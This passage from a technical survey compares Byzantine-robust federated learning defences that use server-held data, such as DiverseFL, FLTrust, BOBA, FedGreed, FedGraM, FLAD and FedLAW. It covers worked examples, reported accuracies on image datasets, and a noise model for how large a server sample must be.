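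Now suppose training has raised the probability of a 3 to 0.9, with the rest spread evenly over the other digits. The angle grows to 135 degrees and the client's gradient is 12.7 times as long as the guiding gradient, so the client now fails both tests. The lengths differ so much because the model is already nearly right about the picture, so the correct label produces a much smaller gradient than the wrong one. Prakash and colleagues saw this pattern in a small neural network trained on MNIST, where three label-flipping clients each passed the direction test in at most 3 of 1,000 rounds and their gradients varied widely in length.

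The inner product can also be positive. If the model is 90% sure that the picture shows an 8, training on either label lowers the probability of 8. The two gradients are then equally long and only 64 degrees apart, so the flipped update passes both tests. This happens only if the model is confidently wrong about the client's images, which is most likely when few honest clients have images of the same digit.

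Two honest clients' gradients can also oppose each other in this way. If one client has a picture of a 3 and the other a picture of an 8, the untrained model's gradients for the two pictures have a negative inner product whenever the pictures share inked pixels. A server that tested the direction of one client's gradient against the other's would reject an honest update.

### The five clients once more

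In the five-client example, suppose that the Byzantine client E holds data from the rare class, as the honest client D does. Because each sample is small, the guiding gradients are close to what honest training would give but not equal to it:

| Client | Sends | Guiding gradient | Inner product | Length ratio | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 1.10 | Yes |
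| D | (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.9 | 1.08 | Yes |
| E | (0, −1) | (0.1, 1) | −1 | 1.00 | No |

The server averages A, B, C and D and gets (0.75, 0.25), which is exactly the honest average. FLTrust got (0.71, 0.08) even with a perfectly representative root dataset. The mirror argument no longer applies because the reflection that swaps the updates of D and E does not swap their guiding gradients.

Part of the improvement over FLTrust comes from accepting or rejecting updates outright instead of weighting them by their cosines. DiverseFL's two tests would also accept D and reject E with the representative reference gradient (0.75, 0.25), but D would pass with a cosine of only 0.32, against 0.98 with its own guiding gradient. If only one honest client in twenty held the rare class, the cosine with the shared reference would be about 0.05, and a small sampling error in the root dataset could turn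 it negative. If the root dataset had no examples of the rare class, D would fail. D passes with its own guiding gradient however rare its data are in the federation.

The distance test would benefit just as much from the change. Accepting D requires ξ = 1.34 with the shared reference gradient, but ξ = 0.25 is enough with D's own guiding gradient.

The rejection of E is less secure than it appears in the table, because it depends on which data E holds. If E held common classes, its guiding gradient might be (0.9, 0.1), and the inner product with (0, −1) would be −0.1, barely enough to reject E. A slightly different sample might give (0.9, −0.1), and the server would then accept E's update, which would cancel D's. A broken computer is unlikely to produce an update nearly at right angles to the gradient from its own data, but an attacker could choose one deliberately.

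### Accuracy in the 2022 experiments

Prakash and colleagues divided the data among 23 clients with the sorted split described earlier. For CIFAR-100, a harder counterpart to CIFAR-10, this split gives each client about five of the 100 classes. Five clients were Byzantine throughout, and all 23 took part in every round. On MNIST they trained softmax regression and a three-layer network. On the photographs they trained VGG-11, a network with eight convolutional layers based on a 2014 design.

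They compared DiverseFL with these defences:

- the coordinate-wise median.
- Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to select some of the updates and then averages, for each parameter, the selected values closest to the median. With 23 clients and 5 Byzantine ones, it selects 13 updates and averages just three values per parameter.
- resampling, an early form of Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing, here with pairs of updates and the median.
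- FLTrust.
- RSA, which they ran only with softmax regression. Each client keeps its own copy of the model, and a penalty discourages the copies from drifting apart.

As an upper limit they used an oracle baseline, in which the server is told which clients are Byzantine and averages only the others.

Prakash and colleagues report that DiverseFL came close to the oracle baseline in every test and beat every other defence, by up to about 16 percentage points. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, sampling 1% of each client's data worked nearly as well as sampling 3%. On CIFAR-100, 3% was clearly better, though DiverseFL still beat the other methods with 1%. Bulyan was too slow to run with VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, so they tested it there with a smaller network.

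With 3% samples, DiverseFL's final accuracy in percent was as follows, with ranges covering noise, sign flipping, label flipping and identical entries:

| Dataset | Oracle, 5 Byzantine | DiverseFL, 5 Byzantine | Oracle, 17 Byzantine | DiverseFL, 17 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.6 | 94.6–94.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.0 | 80.6–80.8 | 28.5 | 28.4–28.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.3 | 41.5–42.4 | 18.1 | 18.0–18.1 |

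With five Byzantine clients, the largest gap is 0.8 points, for label flipping on CIFAR-100. DiverseFL sometimes beats the oracle baseline by 0.1 points, presumably by chance. A server that often rejected honest clients would probably have lost more than 0.8 points, since each client holds so much of the data for its classes.

Some of the attacks were easier to detect than others, though. The MNIST network has about 199,000 parameters, and the noise and identical-entry faults fill the update with values of around 10, so its length is about 4,500. It would pass the length test only if the guiding update were at least 2,200 long. At the starting learning rate of 0.06, that would require a gradient about 37,000 long, far beyond anything in ordinary training. A simple cap on length would stop both faults, so the evidence for comparing each client's direction with its own data comes from sign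 flipping and label flipping. All of these tests also assume that even the Byzantine clients gave the server an honest sample.

The defences without server data did badly because they could not handle the differences between clients' data. In the softmax experiment, resampling was no better than the median even without an attack. Prakash and colleagues take this as evidence that averaging random pairs fails to even out the differences between clients that hold only one or two digits each.

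### Why FLTrust did worse

FLTrust was the strongest of the older methods. Prakash and colleagues gave it a root dataset drawn at random from all the training data, which they call its best case. It remained stable under the four untargeted attacks but was less accurate than DiverseFL, and it was further from the oracle baseline on the photographs than on MNIST.

Prakash and colleagues explain that each client's data differ greatly from the root dataset, so the server loses information when it projects a client's update onto the reference gradient. "Projects" is a loose description, since FLTrust keeps the direction of every update and changes only its length and weight. But with only one or two digits per client, many honest updates are likely to make wide angles with the reference gradient and so get little or no weight. They add that honest updates vary more with bigger networks and more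 complex images, which would explain the larger gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The root dataset was 1% of the training set, or 600 images on MNIST. With 1% samples, DiverseFL's server also holds about 600 images, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. But DiverseFL's server has a record of which client each image came from, and it judges each client using only that client's 26 images. Those are more informative about the client than 600 images drawn from the whole training set.

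In their appendix, Prakash and colleagues write FLTrust's trust score with a plain inner product instead of the cosine, which could have made the comparison unfair by giving longer updates more weight. A client sending huge random noise would then dominate the average whenever its inner product happened to be positive. FLTrust stayed stable under that attack, so the experiments probably used the cosine and the appendix omits it.

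### A backdoor in a class that only attackers hold

Prakash and colleagues also tried a backdoor without a trigger. On MNIST the attackers wanted the model to label every 3 as a 4, and on CIFAR-10 every frog as a ship. All clients with images of the targeted class were Byzantine. They trained on a mixture of these mislabelled images and ordinary ones, and multiplied their updates by 5.

FLTrust kept reasonable accuracy on the other classes but did not stop the backdoor. About half of each attacker's images were ordinary, so some of its updates pointed partly in the same direction as the reference gradient and received a positive weight. In Cao and colleagues' tests, a backdoor rarely succeeded against FLTrust, but only a fifth of the clients were attackers and the honest ones held every class. On Prakash and colleagues' MNIST split, no honest client had any 3s to counteract the attackers'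 data. The root dataset contained correctly labelled 3s, but FLTrust does not include the server's own update in its average.

DiverseFL kept the backdoor's success rate low and matched the oracle baseline on the other classes. The factor of 5 probably made this easier, because it makes an update of normal length about five times as long as the guiding update, and the limit is two. Prakash and colleagues don't report a run with a factor below two, where detection would have depended mostly on the direction test.

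DiverseFL also had an advantage in the scoring. A server that rejects every client with a 3 produces a model never trained on a 3. Such a model seldom labels a 3 as a 4, so the backdoor fails, but it is also unlikely to recognise a 3. The main score covered only the other nine digits, so it did not measure this weakness.

### Losing a class along with a client

When 17 of the 23 clients were Byzantine, DiverseFL again matched the oracle baseline almost exactly. This is a strong result for a detector, since six honest clients would be too few for the median or Krum. But the model reached only 28.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.0% when five clients were Byzantine.

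The oracle baseline did no better, so misjudged clients did not cause the loss. The 17 Byzantine clients held about three-quarters of the training images, and excluding them also loses the classes that no other client holds. In the five-client example, the same happens if D's computer breaks. The server correctly rejects D, averages A, B and C, and gets (1, 0), the same poor result the median gave.

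How much accuracy a model loses depends on which clients are Byzantine. On CIFAR-10, each class fills 2.3 of the 23 clients' shares of the data, so three or four clients hold some of it. If five clients chosen at random are Byzantine, the chance that at least one class disappears from the remaining clients' data is about 5%. On MNIST, the model reached 94.6% accuracy with five Byzantine clients, which implies that every digit was still represented. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images, so a model that had lost one could hardly score above 91%.

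Six honest clients chosen at random would together hold images from six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes on average. A score of 28.5% looks more like that of a model that recognises three classes well and none of the others. That would fit six clients with neighbouring shares of the sorted list, which cover three or four classes. If the honest clients were neighbours, the experiment was close to the worst case, and six honest clients scattered across the list would probably have produced a better score.

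Cutting a sorted list into shares is an extreme way to divide data, but real federations may have an additional problem, because the clients with faults can also be the ones with unusual data. In Prakash and colleagues' hospital example, the rural hospitals with unreliable computers may also have different patients from those in a city. Removing the faulty hospitals would then also remove a type of patient, and average accuracy may barely change if that type is rare. Less data is lost if a computer fails only occasionally, since DiverseFL excludes a client only in the rounds in which its update fails the check, but the simulated clients were Byzantine in every round.

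A better detector cannot restore a missing class, but the server still has the rejected clients' samples. With 3% samples on CIFAR-10, the 17 rejected clients had supplied about 1,100 images in total. DiverseFL computes guiding updates from these images and compares them with the clients' updates, but leaves the guiding updates out of the average. The server could instead use a rejected client's guiding update in place of the bad one, provided that the client's sample has not been corrupted. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on just 100 MNIST images classified 79% of digits correctly, so even small samples might recover part of a lost class.

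### Independent tests are missing

Independent tests of DiverseFL are hard to find, unlike those of FLTrust. The evidence that it nearly matches the oracle baseline therefore comes from the original paper's experiments, which used 23 to 25 clients and standard image datasets.

Newer designs also still use a single root dataset. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vetted root dataset at the server to produce one trusted reference direction, and aims to handle heterogeneous data by correcting updates that diverge from it. The server doesn't need samples from its clients, which is a practical advantage when clients joined the federation to keep their data private.

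## Other ways to use a small sample when clients' data differ

FLTrust's server computes one reference gradient from its whole root dataset, and an update from an honest client with rare data makes a wide angle with that gradient. DiverseFL avoids this problem but needs a sample from every client. Several other designs keep one small sample for all clients and compute something other than a single gradient from it, such as one gradient per class, the loss of each client's model, or each model's internal representation of the sample.

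### One reference gradient for each class

Bao, Wu and He (2024), in *BOBA*, address one kind of heterogeneity, label skew. The clients hold the classes in different proportions, but a given class looks the same at every client. Suppose there are ten classes and γ₁ to γ₁₀ are the gradients on each class alone. A client whose data contain the classes in shares p₁ to p₁₀ then has the expected gradient

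g = p₁γ₁ + p₂γ₂ + … + p₁₀γ₁₀

The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so every honest gradient is a weighted average of the ten class gradients. With two classes, the honest gradients lie on the line segment between γ₁ and γ₂. With three, they lie in a triangle whose corners are the class gradients. With ten, they lie in the nine-dimensional equivalent of a triangle, again with the class gradients as corners. Bao and colleagues checked this on MNIST with a network of about 199,000 parameters and found that most of the variation between honest gradients lay in nine dimensions.

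The server therefore has to find a flat, nine-dimensional surface and the ten corners on it. The clients' gradients can help to locate the surface. They cannot locate the corners, because the server doesn't know which mix of classes any client holds, so it uses labelled examples for that. A round has five steps:

1. The server computes one gradient for each class from its own examples. These ten gradients give a first guess at the surface.
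2. It finds the n − f client gradients nearest to the surface, where f is an upper limit on the number of Byzantine clients. It refits the surface to those gradients and repeats until the surface settles, which took three to five fits per round on average.
3. It replaces each client's gradient with the nearest point on the surface.
4. It works out which shares p₁ to p₁₀ of the class gradients would produce that point, requiring only that they add up to 1.
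5. It accepts a client if none of its shares is below −0.5, and averages the accepted points. If this would leave too few clients, it keeps the n − f clients whose smallest shares are highest.

Step 3 removes nearly all random noise, since a random vector in 199,000 dimensions keeps less than 1% of its length when the server projects it onto nine dimensions. An attacker can still send a long vector that lies on the surface, so the server also needs the shares. An honest client with only 3s should get a share near 1 for that digit and near 0 for the others, and it passes as easily as a client with a typical mix. The limit is −0.5 instead of 0 because the estimates are noisy.

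If the common classes in the five-client example are treated as one class with gradient (1, 0) and the rare class as another with gradient (0, 1), the surface is a line. One line passes through the updates from A, B, C and D, and another through those from A, B, C and E. This is the mirror problem again, but the server's two class gradients lie on the first line, so the fit starts and stays there. The point on that line nearest to E's update (0, −1) is (1, 0), so the server accepts E as if it were a fourth client with common data. The average is (0.8, 0.2), which is closer to the honest average of (0.75, 0.25) than FLTrust's result, so E does little harm even though the server never identifies it as Byzantine.

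An attacker who knows the limit can do somewhat better. If E sends (1.5, −0.5), its shares are 1.5 and −0.5, which the limit just allows, and the average becomes (0.9, 0.1). The limit is quite loose with ten classes, since it allows a share of 5.5 for one class and −0.5 for each of the other nine. Bao and colleagues found that a tighter limit usually reduces accuracy only slightly and that a looser one is riskier.

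### What the class gradients achieved

The experiments had 100 honest clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10, most of them with two classes each, and up to 15 Byzantine clients in addition. The server held 20 images per class. Besides accuracy, Bao and colleagues measured recall, the share of a class's test images that the model recognises, and reported the class whose recall fell furthest below what plain averaging achieves without attackers. The results on CIFAR-10, in percent and percentage points, were:

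| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Largest fall in one class's recall, no attack | Accuracy, worst of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.2 | – | 10.0 |
| Median | 19.7 | 81.4 | 7.7 |
| Krum | 32.6 | 80.8 | 34.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 69.7 | 9.4 | 54.8 |
| BOBA | 69.6 | 2.6 | 68.2 |

Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest Krum scores instead of using only one. On MNIST without attackers, it reached 89.3% accuracy, close to the 90.7% of plain averaging, but recall on one digit fell by 20.1 points. Overall accuracy can hide the loss of a class, so the second column is more useful here. Few other papers on these checks report a similar measure.

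A model trained on the server's 200 images alone reached only 23.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but, as with FLTrust, the small sample was enough to judge clients. In a two-class spam detection test, Bao and colleagues skipped the refitting in step 2 and used the surface from the server's gradients. Accuracy without attackers fell from 93.4% to 84.6%, about the same as for a model trained on the server's data alone. Most of the information in the model therefore comes from the clients.

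None of these experiments included a rare class. Each CIFAR-10 class was about equally common, and roughly 20 clients held each one. *BOBA* proves a bound on the error of the averaged gradient, but the proof assumes that any n − 2f honest clients together cover every direction of the surface. This assumption fails if only one honest client holds a class and f ≥ 1. BOBA handled D correctly in the five-client example because of where the fit started, and with a noisier start it might have fit the other line.

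Label skew is also only one way that clients' data can differ. Two hospitals may see the same disease in patients of different ages, or photograph it with different cameras. Their gradients for that disease would then differ, and step 3 would erase any part of the difference that lies off the surface. The method therefore protects a client with an unusual mix of classes, but not one with unusual examples of a common class.

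### Scoring each model by its loss

A server can also ignore gradients and use its sample to test each client's model, as in Zeno. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) compute the loss of every returned model on the server's data and split the losses into two groups with 2-means clustering. The clustering starts with the lowest and highest losses as centres, then repeatedly assigns each loss to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the mean of its group. The server averages the models in the low-loss group. The method does not require an estimate of the number of Byzantine clients.

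A short argument explains why ranking by loss works at all. Let f be the true average loss and f₀ the loss on the server's sample, and suppose they never differ by more than δ. If the server keeps only the model with the lowest f₀, that model's f₀ is at most the average f₀ of the honest models, whatever the attackers sent. Switching from f₀ to f costs at most δ on each side, so

f(new model) ≤ average of f over the honest clients' models + 2δ

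The right-hand side no longer depends on the attackers. Even if an attacker sent the winning model, that model is at least as good on the server's data as every honest client's model, so one honest client is enough.

Under label skew, however, the inequality is a weak guarantee, because it compares the new model only with honest clients' individual models, each of which may be poor on the full range of classes even though their average is good. Kritharakis and colleagues tested the clustering on identically distributed data and left heterogeneous data to future work. With five of ten clients Byzantine, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 64.9% and 65.5% under three attacks, compared with 67.0% without an attack. Multi-Krum did equally well on CIFAR-10 when the server supplied the expected number of attackers, but label flipping on MNIST cut its accuracy to 49.8%, compared with 98.4% for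 the clustering.

The five-client example suggests how two-means clustering would handle heterogeneous data. If nobody attacks, A, B and C have equal low losses and D has a higher one. Two-means clustering always makes two groups when the losses differ, so it puts D alone in the higher group and the server discards it. If the attacker E is present, its loss is higher still, and for a simple quadratic loss, D's loss is exactly halfway between E's and that of A, B and C. An attacker with a much higher loss than E's would raise the upper cluster's centre and leave D in the low group, so whether the server keeps an honest client depends on how high the attackers' losses are.

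*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers, replaces the clustering with a rule based on combinations of models. The server sorts the models by their loss on its data and starts with the best. It then averages in the second-best and keeps the average if the loss falls. It continues down the list one model at a time and stops at the first that doesn't lower the loss. Scoring n models and testing the averages takes at most 2n − 1 evaluations.

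This rule can accept an honest client whose own model is poor if including that model improves the average, which depends on how long the training steps are. Suppose the server's loss is the squared distance from its best point, which lies in the direction of the honest average (0.75, 0.25). A, B and C come first in the order, then D, then E. (The models of A, B and C must differ slightly, since adding an identical model would leave the loss unchanged and the rule would stop.) If the best point is at (0.75, 0.25), adding D lowers the loss and adding E raises it, so the server obtains the honest average. If the best point is more than 1.5 times as far away, adding D raises the loss and the server stops at (1, 0). Far from the best point, moving quickly in the common direction helps most, and including D slows that down. FedGreed should therefore treat rare data better when clients train for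 long before they report.

### Where ranking by loss breaks down

Kritharakis and colleagues did test FedGreed on heterogeneous data, with ten clients and a Dirichlet split. A parameter of 1 gave mild differences and 0.1 strong ones. Without attackers, FedGreed matched plain averaging even with the strong split. With three attackers, accuracy in percent on Fashion-MNIST was:

| Attack and split | FedGreed | Multi-Krum | Median |
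|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, mild | 87.3 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Label flipping, strong | 77.8 | 59.8 | 73.0 |
| Random noise, mild | 87.7 | 87.6 | 81.6 |
| Random noise, strong | 19.4 | 79.8 | 64.8 |

In the mild setting, FedGreed withstood far more attackers than its rivals. With eight of the ten clients flipping labels, its accuracy was 82.7%, while every other rule fell below 2%. But when the data differed strongly, it failed against random noise, one of the crudest attacks. Its accuracy fell below 20% in seven of the nine runs that combined noise with the strong split, though Kritharakis and colleagues call this vulnerability rare.

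They explain that an honest client with very skewed data may make so little progress on the server's loss that its model looks no better than noise. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, makes this worse. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct class, so a model that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. A model trained only on frogs until it is 99.9% sure that every picture shows a frog has a loss of about 8.2 on a balanced sample. An attacker's model can therefore rank above this honest client's model just by being less confident in its wrong answers.

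The server in these experiments also had much more data than in FLTrust. It scored the models on 5,000 labelled images, half of the standard test set, where FLTrust uses 100. Bao and colleagues tested a simpler rule of this kind, from the work by Fang that preceded FLTrust, with 20 images per class. It keeps the n − f models with the lowest loss. On MNIST with no attackers, recall on one digit fell by 24.8 points. When the attackers sent the honest average with its sign reversed and its length multiplied by 20, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 23.3%, compared with 68.8% for BOBA. Another rule from Fang's work uses each client's effect on the loss of the averaged model. It withstood the reversed average, but random noise reduced its accuracy to 10%.

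### Looking inside the models

An image classifier first turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and then picks a class from the embedding. In a good model, pictures of different classes have clearly different embeddings. *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to judge models with a single image per class, because accuracy on so few images would be too coarse to rank them.

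The server runs its ten images through each client's model, scales the ten embeddings to length 1 and computes the cosine of the angle between every pair. These cosines form a ten-by-ten table, the Gram matrix. Each model's score is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If all ten embeddings are at right angles to each other, only the diagonal entries are nonzero and the score is √10, or about 3.2. If the model gives all ten images the same embedding, every entry is 1 and the score is 10. The server drops the 30% of models with the highest scores and averages the rest.

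The main experiments had 500 clients, a tenth of them malicious, and 50 random clients took part in each round. The server thus dropped 15 models per round when about five were malicious, so on average it discarded the models of at least ten honest clients. Wu and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10 without an attack. With 15% of the clients malicious and a Dirichlet parameter of 1, accuracy stayed between 72.6% and 73.9% under three attacks that disguise malicious updates as honest ones, while the best of three other defences reached 62.7%, 70.4% and 50.8%. These are the highest accuracies at any point in training, so a model whose accuracy later collapsed would still have scored well.

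Training on only one or two classes does little to keep the other classes apart, so an honest client with such data is likely to see its score rise, and the server may drop it. Wu and colleagues do not report which honest clients the server dropped. An attacker can also target the score directly. When malicious clients ignored the labels and trained their models to spread all embeddings apart, accuracy on nearly uniform CIFAR-10 data fell to 22.0%. Applying a trimmed mean after the check brought accuracy back to 72.3%, because these models differ so much from honest ones. With strongly heterogeneous data, accuracy under the same combination reached 65.8%.

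*FLAD* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the server learn which features of an update to examine. Each round, the server trains copies of the current model on batches of its clean data to produce honest example updates. It splits the updates into parts and, for each part, trains a small neural network to output 1 on the honest examples. It then runs the clients' updates through these networks, groups the outputs with DBSCAN, a clustering method, and rejects updates whose features lie far from those of its own examples.

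Training uses only honest examples, all with the target 1, so it doesn't penalise a network that outputs 1 for every input. The method relies on the networks responding differently to updates unlike those in the training data. The networks are also large, because the first hidden layer has a tenth as many units as the part has parameters. A part with 100,000 parameters needs a billion connections in that layer alone.

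Tang and colleagues report that accuracy stays high when the server holds 0.5% of the training data, or when its data have a distribution bias of 0.8. If they measure bias as Cao and colleagues do, this would be a clear improvement on FLTrust, which learned nothing on CIFAR-10 at that level. But all the examples of honest updates still come from the server's mix of data. A client with one rare class produces an update unlike any of them. FLAD rejects outliers outright, whereas FLTrust would have given some of them a small weight.

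### When the server's sample lacks a class

The five methods require quite different samples and treat rare data differently. The last column of the table covers the case where the rare class is in the server's sample.

| Method | Server's data | Updates the server uses | Honest client with a rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOBA | 20 images per class; 5 may be enough | Those that fit a mixture of class gradients | Accepted with full weight if the surface includes its class |
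| Loss clustering | 4,000–5,000 test images | The lower-loss group | At risk, even with no attackers |
| FedGreed | 5,000 test images | The best models, for as long as each addition lowers the loss | Accepted if it improves the average |
| FedGraM | One image per class | The 70% with the best-separated embeddings | At risk if its model confuses other classes |
| FLAD | 0.5% of the training data | Those with features close to the server's examples | Probably rejected |

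Suppose that D's class is missing from the sample. BOBA's server has only the class gradient (1, 0), so the surface shrinks to a single point and every update becomes (1, 0). D passes the check, but its contribution is lost before the server averages the updates. In a model with ten classes, nine of them in the sample, the server would replace D's gradient with a point that mixes the other nine. Whether the server accepted or rejected that point, D's class would gain little unless enough other clients held that class to tilt the surface.

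The loss-based rules do no better. If the best point for the server's sample lies on the horizontal axis, D and E have the same loss, so neither rule can distinguish them. In practice D may do worse than a careful attacker, because training on the missing class alone can reduce the model's accuracy on the classes the server tests.

FedGraM is the only one of the five that has been tested directly with whole classes missing from the sample. Wu and colleagues cut the sample to 50% and then 30% of the classes on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and to 50% and 10% on CIFAR-100. The defence still held against some attacks, but it failed on all three datasets against MinSum, an attack that pushes against the honest average while staying close to the honest updates overall. Wu and colleagues suggest that the score no longer captures how a model behaves when some classes are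 missing. The test shows that gaps in the sample let some attacks succeed, but overall accuracy does not show whether honest clients with the missing classes lost influence.

FLAD's bias test probably leaves a few examples of every class in the sample, as Cao and colleagues' test does at 0.8, so it does not cover a sample that lacks a class entirely. In that case, D's update would resemble the server's examples even less.

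Xiao and colleagues correct an update instead of rejecting it, which would keep D in the average. But if the trusted direction is (1, 0) and the correction depends only on an update's length and its angle to that direction, D and E still cancel, as they can under centred clipping.

A better remedy is to get examples of the missing class from the clients. Wu and colleagues propose that one of the data owners could act as the server, or that all clients could contribute to a shared sample. If the client acting as the server lacked the class, the gap would remain, but a pooled sample would include the class once D contributed. For BOBA, about five examples of each class would probably be enough, however many clients hold that class. Pooling requires less data than DiverseFL does, but it lets a dishonest contributor affect how the server evaluates every client.

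### Learning the weights without a sample

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, dispense with server data and let the clients' own losses decide. Their method, FedLAW, treats the weight of each client as something to optimise along with the model:

minimise w₁F₁(θ) + … + wₙFₙ(θ) over both θ and the weights

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, none may exceed a cap t, and at most s of them can be non-zero. If s is the number of honest clients and t is 1/s, the server must give s clients equal weight and drop the rest. A higher cap lets the server favour some clients, which Parsa and colleagues want because removing attackers can leave the labels unbalanced among the remaining clients.

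Each round takes two exchanges. The clients send their gradients, and the server makes a trial step with the current weights. It sends the trial model to the clients, who return their losses and gradients on it. The server raises a client's weight if that client's gradient pointed in a direction that lowers the weighted loss, and reduces the weight in proportion to the client's reported loss. It then sets all but the s largest weights to zero, applies the cap, and makes the real step.

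Parsa and colleagues prove an error bound for n ≥ 2b + 2, where n is the number of clients and b the number of Byzantine ones, so FedLAW requires an honest majority, unlike FLTrust or FedGreed. In one experiment with strongly heterogeneous MNIST data, 40% of the clients sent reversed gradients. The honest clients' weights soon stabilized, while the attackers' weights stayed close to zero. The experiment compared FedLAW with Krum, Bulyan with and without bucketing, the median, the trimmed mean and a rule based on the Huber loss. None of these other methods uses server data, so the comparison does not show whether learned weights can replace a trusted sample.

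The objective can favor a Byzantine client over an honest client with a rare class. A weighted sum of losses is smallest when the weight goes to clients with low losses. An honest client with a rare class tends to have a high loss because the model has not yet learned its data, while a Byzantine client can report any loss. In the five-client example with equal starting weights, s = 4 and t = 1/4, the trial step is (0.6, 0), which is at right angles to both D and E. If the gradients barely change after the trial step, alignment gives neither client an advantage, so the server chooses between them by reported loss. D truthfully reports a high loss and E reports zero, so the server drops D. Averaging the other four gives (0.75, −0.25), which makes the model worse at the rare class. Plain averaging of all five would have left its performance on that class unchanged.

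## How well a small sample predicts an honest update

FedLAW keeps no data at the server, so it has to rely on the losses that clients report. A server with a sample of data can check clients itself if the sample predicts well what an honest client will send. DiverseFL depends most heavily on this prediction. In its first experiment, each client averages the gradients of 300 images, and the server predicts that average from 30 images. If the prediction is poor, the server makes false flags, marking honest clients as Byzantine.

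*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data Distribution* (Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020), another version of the DiverseFL paper, leaves the theory of sample size to future work. A short, rough model still gives an idea of when to expect false flags.

### A simple model of the noise

Let g be the client's true gradient, averaged over all of its data. The gradient on a single example is g plus noise, and v is the variance of that noise, added up over all parameters. Averaging over m examples reduces the variance to v/m. If the client averages m examples and the server s, the squared lengths of their gradients are on average ‖g‖² + v/m and ‖g‖² + v/s. Writing r for v/‖g‖², the typical ratio of the client's length to the server's is

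√((1 + r/m) / (1 + r/s))

Noise makes a gradient longer on average. The server has fewer examples than the client, so its gradient is noisier, its prediction is too long, and an honest client's update looks too short. As r grows, the ratio of the update's length to the predicted length falls towards √(s/m), which is 0.32 when the client has 300 examples and the server has 30. DiverseFL's length test requires a ratio of at least 0.5.

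The direction test depends on the inner product of the two gradients. Suppose the noise is spread evenly over d directions that include the direction of g. Divided by ‖g‖², the inner product then has a mean of 1 and a variance of

(r/d)(1/m + 1/s) + r²/(dms)

An honest client fails when chance pushes the inner product below zero. With m = 300 and s = 30, the model gives these values:

| r | Typical length ratio | Typical angle if d is large | Standard deviation, d = 200,000 | Standard deviation, d = 10 |
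|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 32° | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 55° | 0.003 | 0.46 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 71° | 0.006 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 85° | 0.03 | 3.8 |

The length test starts to flag honest clients once r exceeds 150. The direction test can keep accepting them at much larger r. At r = 1,000, the honest update is nearly at right angles to its guiding gradient, but if the noise is spread over 200,000 directions, the inner product is still positive almost every time because the many independent errors cancel. If the noise is spread over only 10 directions, the errors don't cancel, and the test flags an honest client about four times in ten.

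The small neural network that DiverseFL trained on MNIST has about 200,000 parameters, so d is 200,000 in the best case, where the noise is spread evenly. Real noise is less even, and the d in the last term of the variance then becomes v² divided by the sum of the squared variances along the separate directions. If half of the noise lies along a single direction, this effective d is at most 4, however many directions share the other half.

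For example, a softmax regression model gives every picture the same ten probabilities before training, so if a client holds a single digit, each example's gradient is the picture multiplied by one fixed vector. The noise can then span at most 784 directions, one per pixel, although the model has 7,850 parameters. The effective number is lower still because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together.

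### Measured values of r

Researchers have measured r for a different purpose, which is choosing batch sizes for training on ordinary pooled data. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, call it the simple noise scale. They found these values at the start of training and on average over a run:

| Dataset | r at the start | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 900 |
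| SVHN | 300 | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 30,000 |

This increase is expected because the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches its optimum, while the noise stays roughly the same. r also depends on the learning rate. When McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 mid-run, r rose by a factor of 16, then returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. Training schedules usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so false flags should become more likely late in a run.

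*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured r in more than 400 training runs with newer models. r reached tens of thousands of images for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, about a million tokens (word fragments) for language models, and hundreds of images for image generators. At the same loss, r was similar for small and large models, so a larger model does not need a larger sample merely because it has more parameters. It may need one later in training if it reaches a lower loss.

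When the client's batch is ten times the server's sample, as with 300 and 30, the length test tolerates an r of up to five times the sample size. The server would therefore need a sample from every client of 400 images if r were 2,000 images, or 200,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, if r were a million tokens. DiverseFL would be unworkable for language models on phones if clients' gradients were that noisy.

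Published figures for the "critical batch size", the largest batch that still uses data efficiently, cannot be used in place of r. McCandlish and colleagues found that the two agree to within about a factor of ten. But in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured both on language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and found that r was several orders of magnitude lower. The check depends on r, so a large critical batch size does not by itself imply that the server needs a large sample.

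### Why unequal data make prediction easier

All these values come from pooled data, where the gradient is zero at the optimum. In a federation with heterogeneous data, only the average of the clients' gradients is zero there. Take a model with one parameter θ and two clients whose losses are (θ − 1)²/2 and (θ + 1)²/2. The average loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the clients' gradients are −1 and +1. If the noise has variance 50, then r is 50 for both clients and stays there however long training continues. If both clients had the loss θ²/2 instead, their gradients would be zero at the optimum, and the direction test would do no better than chance.

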